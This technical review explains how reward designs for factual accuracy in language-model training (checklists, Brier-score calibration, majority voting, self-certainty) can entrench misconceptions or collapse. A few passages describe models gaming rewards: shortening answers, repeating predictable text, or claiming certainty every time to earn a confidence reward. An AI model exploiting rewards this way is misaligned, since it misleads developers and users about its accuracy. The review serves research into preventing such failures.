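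Checking in advance also saves time. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

The checklist has an advantage over ordinary rewards for correcting misconceptions, because it can preserve a rare correct answer. If 10% of the base model's answers state that knuckle cracking is harmless, there is a 57% chance that at least one of its eight samples does. If Wikipedia then confirmed the claim and the claim stayed on the checklist, the model would be rewarded for including it every time the question came up. A firmly learned myth remains a problem, because a correction that never appears in the samples can't enter the checklist.

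The truthfulness model may still penalize the myth if a check against Wikipedia during preparation showed it to be false. For a myth that wasn't checked, the model relies mostly on what it learned in pretraining, which may include the myth. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring rewards to the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they count on the Wikipedia labels to limit this.

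### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that can't produce the correction could at least express doubt about the myth. Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it has no reason to, since a wild guess costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1, along with its answer. The reward is

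$$R(y,q,y^*)=\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]-\big(q-\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\big)^2$$

where $y^*$ is the known correct answer. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Combining the two terms might seem to tempt the model to give answers that are certain to be wrong, because their confidence is easy to get right. A short calculation shows why it doesn't. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

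$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, and it is then $p^2$. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds for similar scores as long as they are bounded. The logarithmic score, which is also common, is unbounded and doesn't work. Under it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence.

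The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs with each question. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The table also gives averages over six datasets that weren't used in training, including trivia, science and mathematics.

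| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, it halved the error, while the ordinary correctness reward increased it. Better calibration therefore partly carries over to new subjects, although the remaining error of 0.21 is large.

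Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward could be especially useful for a firmly learned myth. If every answer in a group repeats the myth, a correctness reward alone gives them all zero and the model learns nothing. With the Brier term, answers that state the myth less confidently score higher, so training can lower the model's confidence in it even when no sample contains the truth.

But both terms of the reward depend on $y^*$. If the answer key lists "knuckle cracking causes arthritis" as correct, $p$ becomes the chance of agreeing with the key, and the reward is highest when the model states the myth with complete confidence. Using the majority answer among the model's own samples as the key would have the same effect when most samples repeat the myth.

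### When the source or the checker is wrong

Automatic checkers make a fair number of mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues tested theirs on separate sets of examples. The model that compares answers with the checklist was right on 73 of 81 English questions (90%) and 88% of 147 Chinese ones. The truthfulness model for Qwen2.5-14B was right on 83.5% of 3,000 claims, half of them true and half false.

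Real answers contain a far smaller share of false claims than that test. Of the 14B model's claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted, only about 4.6% were refuted. If the truthfulness model is equally accurate on true and false claims, then out of 1,000 such claims it would flag 38 false ones and 157 true ones, so about four in five of the claims it flagged would be true.

Training can tolerate many errors of this kind if they are random. Suppose a checker fails to reward a true answer with probability $a$ and wrongly rewards a false one with probability $b$. The average advantage of the true answer is

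$$(1-a)-b$$

With both error rates at 16.5%, the true answer still earns 0.67 more on average than the false one, so training pushes the model toward the truth. But errors about a misconception are rarely random. If the checker's sources state the myth, $a$ and $b$ are both close to 1 for that question, and the true answer earns about 1 less than the false one. A checker that judges 95% of all claims correctly could still get the same myth wrong every time, so its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how it handles misconceptions.

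Sources can also disagree. If some retrieved pages repeat the knuckle myth and others debunk it, the myth and the correction each contradict some of the pages. A strict all-or-nothing checker would then give both answers 0 and reward only declining to answer. VeriScore might rate either claim as supported, depending on which pages its verifier weights more heavily.

Sources also don't cover every claim. Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted about 17% of the claims that Li, Wang and colleagues extracted from the 14B model's answers. The all-or-nothing reward does not penalize such claims, so it can miss myths that nobody has debunked. VeriScore gives no credit for them, which discourages obscure claims even when they are true.

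The way developers search for sources can make them more likely to find a biased one. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their web pages by searching for the existing response to each training question. The questions came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, so a chatbot presumably wrote the responses. If a response repeated a myth, the search could have favoured pages that repeat it too. For a famous myth such as the one about knuckles, most search results probably debunk it anyway. The risk is greater for a belief that appears on many pages but is rarely examined, such as outdated medical advice.

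A shared error of this kind would also be hard to notice in the results, because Li, Wang and colleagues used the same language model and the same copy of Wikipedia to label their training claims and later to compute FActScore. The benchmarks in these five studies mostly test biographies, explanations and answers to trivia or exam questions, and don't specifically target popular misconceptions.

Developers could test the checker before training with it. They could take a few hundred myths whose corrections experts have confirmed, submit each myth and its correction as separate answers, and see which gets the higher reward. Including true claims that sound like myths would show whether the checker gives higher rewards to denials regardless of the evidence.

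## Why rewards from the model's own confidence entrench its errors

Checking answers against sources takes a lot of work, and rewarding exact answers requires an answer key. Researchers have tried to avoid both by basing the reward on the model's own confidence. FactTune-MC did this once, ranking a fixed set of answers by how consistently a model answered questions about them. Online reinforcement learning does it repeatedly, so each round of training changes the confidence that determines the next reward.

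He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) divide these self-confidence rewards into two kinds in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Certainty rewards come from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it writes, so answers written with high confidence score high. Agreement rewards come from comparing several sampled answers to the same question, most commonly by majority voting. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct without any outside check. Answers that match it earn 1 and all others earn 0.

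### How the favoured answer takes over

Under majority voting, the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective multiplies only the majority answer's probability by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. If that answer starts with probability $p$, its new probability is therefore

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Suppose a model says 60% of the time that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, 30% of the time that it is harmless, and 10% of the time something else. With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.4. The table shows how the three probabilities change, assuming the vote picks the model's most probable answer and the second round starts from the model produced by the first.

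| | Myth | Truth | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Majority reward, one round | 0.917 | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Majority reward, two rounds | 0.988 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Reference-based reward for the truth, one round | 0.206 | 0.760 | 0.034 |

The same formula produces both outcomes, and only the rewarded answer differs. After one round with the reference-based reward, the correct answer is also the majority answer, so rewarding the majority vote would then make the correct answer more likely too.

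Majority voting also makes later correction much harder. Before training, eight sampled answers have a 94% chance of including at least one that is true. After two rounds of majority voting, the chance is 7%, so a fact-checker brought in then would rarely find a true answer to reward.

Certainty rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to an answer, the exact solution raises each probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta=0.5$ the power is 3, and the myth's probability rises from 0.600 to 0.885 in one round.

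He and colleagues prove that under repeated majority voting, the majority answer's probability approaches 1, whether or not the answer is true. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that its probability rises at every step, and they report experiments that support both assumptions. The probability of all other answers is multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, or 0.14 in the example, which matches the fall from 0.083 to 0.012.

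That speed applies to the exact solution, while real training usually takes one small step per round. A probability that rises at every step could also level off below 1. The result also depends on updating the reference model. If the developer kept the original model as the reference throughout, the exact solution would stay at 0.917. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to its extent or speed.

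### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared majority voting with ordinary training on the correct answers, and tested both on three sets of competition problems.

At first, rewards based on majority votes worked as well as rewards based on the correct answers, and sometimes better. This makes sense if the model's most common answer is usually right, because training then makes it give that answer more often. But continued training led to what researchers call collapse. The majority-vote reward kept rising as the model's answers agreed more often, while accuracy fell, so agreement became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct.

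The researchers tried five self-confidence rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to worse performance. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. The rewards also failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
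| Majority voting | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens | Repetitive text |

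An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it and the probability reward favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but a model can then raise its average by repeating phrases that are easy to predict. Overly short or repetitive answers would be easy to spot in a chatbot, but a slow decline under majority voting would be harder to notice because the answers would still look normal.

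He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, but the time it takes varies greatly between models. Under majority voting, the rewards for the base model Llama-3.1-8B stopped matching the correct answers by step 40. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on reasoning, over 80% of the rewards remained correct throughout the run. A developer who tested only a model of this kind might miss the problem.

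#### One problem at a time

Average accuracy doesn't show whether training corrects individual errors. He et al. therefore took 25 mathematics problems and trained a separate copy of the model on each one for 100 epochs, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its most probable answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

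In the two corrected cases, the solution with the highest reward was usually right even though the model's most probable answer was wrong. This can happen because the reward covers the whole solution, so a less common answer can receive the highest reward if the model is more certain while writing the reasoning for it. A short factual answer contains little or no reasoning, so the reward is probably less likely to correct a myth in this way.

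### Wrong pseudo-labels and the price of true ones

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models by majority voting, then repeated the training, giving zero weight to questions whose majority answer was wrong. The original runs improved and then collapsed, while the runs that excluded wrong labels remained stable. In the collapsing runs, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell steadily before accuracy dropped sharply. The same pattern appeared with Phi4-mini-instruct, a model from a different family, and on logic puzzles.

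This is strong evidence that the errors, rather than majority voting itself, cause most of the damage. But masking the errors requires knowing the correct answers, so it can't help someone who doesn't have those answers.

Wang, Lu and colleagues instead asked how much a developer could gain by buying correct answers for 20% of the questions. Their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers whose inputs are the model's internal activations and the lengths and distribution of its answers. One estimates which pseudo-labels are reliable, and the other estimates which questions' true labels would change training the most. On mathematics, CARE keeps the 10 to 25% of questions whose pseudo-labels look most reliable, uses purchased true labels for another 20%, and discards the rest.

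The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| True labels for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

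CARE closed between 55% and 100% of the gap between majority votes and full labelling. Labelling the same number of questions at random barely helped, because the model still trained on wrong majority votes for the other 80%. Random labelling did better when the researchers trained only on the labelled questions, so using the majority votes was worse than leaving the other questions out. The researchers aimed to maximize each run's best score, so the table probably understates the harm to a developer who trains past the peak.

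#### Which labels are worth buying

To rank questions, the second classifier predicts a quantity called the corrective advantage gap:

$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

Here $A$ is the list of GRPO advantages that a group of sampled answers would receive with the true label, and $\tilde A$ is the list they receive with the pseudo-label. These advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The double bars are the length of the difference between the two lists.

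Suppose six of eight answers repeat the knuckle myth and two say that cracking is harmless. The majority vote rewards the six, while the true label would reward the two. The two lists are then exact opposites, and the gap is 5.66, the largest possible for eight answers, so this question is well worth paying to label.

If all eight answers repeat the myth, however, the gap is zero. Every answer gets a reward of 1 under the majority vote and 0 under the true label, so neither label provides a training signal. Under CARE, there would be no reason to acquire the true label, even though the misconception is firmest on this question. To use the correct answer, a developer would have to train on it directly, for example as an SFT target or as the preferred answer in a pair.

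The experiments covered only mathematics and logic, using models with at most 8 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the first classifier could recognize a myth as unreliable when the model is confident in it. Its access to the model's activations might help, since probes of activations detect some errors that agreement misses.

### Errors that more samples don't remove

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* why sampling more answers reduces only one of two kinds of error in pseudo-labels. It helps when the sample is unrepresentative and its majority answer differs from the one the model favours, but not when the model favours a wrong answer.

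For a question with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. If the model gives $m$ answers, the probability $V$ of an unrepresentative majority satisfies

$$V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

This limit falls quickly as $m$ grows, but the share of questions on which the model favours the wrong answer doesn't depend on $m$. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that finding those questions generally requires outside information.

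Sampling more answers can entrench a misconception further, because the truth is less likely to win the majority vote by chance and be rewarded. If a model gives the truth 40% of the time and the myth 60%, the truth wins a vote among three answers 35% of the time. With nine answers it wins 27% of the time, and with 101 answers only about 2%.

The researchers also trained five small models by majority voting on several benchmarks, without using the correct answers. Accuracy rose by 7 to 12 points on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, but changed by only −0.8 to +2.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models had started at 24 to 34% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so their majority answers were probably wrong on most questions. The small gains fit the idea that voting mainly helps where the model already favours the correct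 answer. However, the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the GPQA-Diamond questions are too specialized to involve popular myths.

#### Adding an outside check to the vote

One way to supply outside information is to give extra votes to answers that pass a check. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) do this to prevent false-popular mode collapse, their term for a frequent wrong answer becoming entrenched. They have a language model turn each solution into a short computer program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts for more than one vote.

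With this change, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 15.8% after ordinary majority voting. On MATH-500, an easier set, the gain was smaller, from 73.0% to 74.6%, and within the variation between runs. Wrong majorities were more common on the harder problems, which may explain why checking helped more there.

Suppose 12 of 20 answers to the knuckle question repeat the myth and six give the truth. If a check confirmed those six and each then counted as three votes, the truth would have 18 votes to the myth's 12. But no program can compute whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, so the check would have to consult medical sources.

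He et al. also had a model check its own work, on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number. Finding such an expression takes trial and error, while checking one takes a single calculation. The model's judgments worked much better as a reward than its certainty did, and accuracy rose without collapsing. Checking has no such advantage when the answer concerns a myth, because the model would judge the answer using the same mistaken belief that produced it.

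### Small datasets and wrong majorities that help

Majority voting doesn't always cause collapse. When He and colleagues trained on subsets of their mathematics problems for 600 steps, performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the smaller experiments with three random seeds and got the same result. They suggest that a model can memorize its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After training on 32 problems, its output probabilities had moved about half as far from the original model's as they had after training on 512.

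The model was then trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. It became confident in the wrong answers, and after 100 steps its pseudo-labels were never correct, but its accuracy on other competition problems improved. In a related experiment, the model was trained separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. Each time, it correctly solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

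The six-problem experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because its two test problems were the same two that direct training had corrected earlier. The model was already close to getting them right. The experiment shows that such improvements can occur, but not how often.

The gains on competition problems are more convincing, but they may not come from better mathematics. Base models often lose marks because they don't finish an answer or put it in the expected format, and any training that makes them more consistent can fix this. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes early gains to this effect. Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that even random rewards improve some base models. Better formatting would not make a model more likely to answer truthfully about a myth.

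For misconceptions, the most important part of this result is that the 32 wrong answers became firmer, although the model as a whole did not collapse. A developer who trained on a short list of questions about myths could see better benchmark scores while the myths became harder to remove.

A small dataset doesn't guarantee stability either. In experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, majority voting on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 collapsed in two of the five models. Before training, these two had answered fewer than 1% of the problems correctly, so the vote had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

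### How collapse spreads between questions

Ding attributes the effect of dataset size to parameters that the questions share. If training on a question changed only the answer to that question, the number of questions wouldn't matter. But some changes to a model's weights shift many answers at once, for example by making the model more likely to say "no" to everything.

Ding's mathematical model has $N$ questions, each with two possible answers. The score $z_i$ is the logarithm of the odds of the first answer to question $i$. It is positive if the model favours that answer and negative if it favours the other. On average, the score changes at the rate

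$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $t$ counts training updates and $\eta$ is the step size. $F(z_i)$ is the push from majority voting towards the model's most likely answer, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer.

The first term makes the model more confident in its existing answer to each question. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each question takes up a smaller share of training. The second term pushes all the answers in the same direction and doesn't weaken with $N$. If the model favours each answer on half of the questions, the pushes cancel and $\langle F\rangle$ is zero. But sampling is random, so one answer soon gets slightly ahead, and its lead grows while many questions are still undecided. When there are more questions, they stay undecided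 for longer, so the lead has more time to grow and can eventually make the model give the same answer to every question.

In one set of simulations, where each favoured answer started at 62%, collapse became more likely than not above about 540 questions. In runs that collapsed, the model gave the same answer to every question, so accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Doubling $\lambda$ cut the threshold number of questions to less than a quarter. With three samples per question, collapse never occurred when every favoured answer started above about 79%.

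Ding also trained a small transformer to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version designed to cancel any shared push towards one answer never collapsed, but it did collapse when a shared push was added. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse. The theory was less successful at predicting when collapse would happen. Predictions made from the network before it was trained by voting matched the outcome in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk. One network that was predicted to be stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

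Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the application to misconceptions is speculative. If a developer used majority voting on yes-or-no questions about common beliefs, and the language model leaned slightly towards "no", training could lead it to answer "no" to everything, including true claims. According to the mathematical model, this might not happen for myths the language model believes very confidently, but it would then keep affirming those myths.

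### Self-training on factual questions

Most of these experiments used mathematics, but Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, used factual questions, without a reward or a vote. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two collections of questions with short factual answers. They fine-tuned the model on its own answers, whether right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested the fine-tuned model on 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam.

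Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became more confident. On the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or about eight more errors in 120 questions. A related measure that gives more weight to confident answers fell in all three runs by more than chance would explain. This matters because users are most likely to trust the answers that a model states with confidence.

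Self-training doesn't have to increase confidence. If the model trains once on exact random samples from its own probabilities, the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

$\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. The probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so no change to the weights can raise that sum. In the knuckle example, training would push the model towards the myth 60% of the time and towards other answers 40% of the time, and these updates would cancel out on average.

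Sumit and colleagues traced most of the extra confidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common sampling method that excludes improbable tokens. The entropy of the model's answers (a measure of its uncertainty) fell by 60% in four rounds with both practices and stayed flat without them, although the researchers ran the version without them only once. In another single run, they kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round, which made the overconfidence worse. Choosing answers this way favors those the model is already confident in, much as a self-confidence reward does.

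They also found that one adjustment per round, made without using correct answers, could largely restore the model's overall calibration. The adjustment changes the temperature, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer it favours. Its confidence in a myth might fall from 0.988 back to 0.6, but it would still favour the myth over the truth.

### How often do factual errors agree?

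Majority voting can entrench a factual error only if the model repeats that error in most of its answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model 100 TriviaQA questions, then asked each question three more times. They removed one question whose answer was disputed and checked every apparent error by hand.

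| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 99 | 99 |
| Errors | 9 | 8 |
| Errors repeated in all three extra answers | 4 | 2 |
| How well agreement separates right from wrong answers | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| How well stated confidence separates them | 95.6% | 93.7% |

The last two rows give the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%.

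Six of the 17 errors had unanimous support, so errors that majority voting would reinforce do occur outside mathematics. It isn't clear how consistently the model makes these errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 79% of the time will repeat it in all three extra answers about half the time. Seventeen errors are also too few for a precise estimate.

Meyer and colleagues write that self-consistency can amplify shared misconceptions, but they didn't train any models, so they observed agreement on errors rather than amplification. Their examples include wrong answers about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance, but they don't show that many people believe either one. The question they removed as disputed was about the origin of French fries, about which popular belief may well be wrong. TriviaQA mostly tests obscure knowledge, so errors on it probably include more fabrications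 and fewer myths than errors on questions about common misconceptions would.

The models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so majority voting on TriviaQA would probably reinforce mostly true answers at first. Average accuracy could rise while the unanimous errors remained. On questions chosen because people often get them wrong, the majority answer could be wrong much more often, and accuracy might initially improve little or not at all.

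Stated confidence was a much better guide than agreement, because the models often gave lower confidence to a wrong answer even when they repeated it. But it still isn't a safe reward, since a model rewarded for high confidence could get the full reward by claiming to be certain every time. The Brier-score reward prevents this, but it requires a known correct answer for comparison. Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide which claims to check against outside sources, rather than as evidence that a claim is true.
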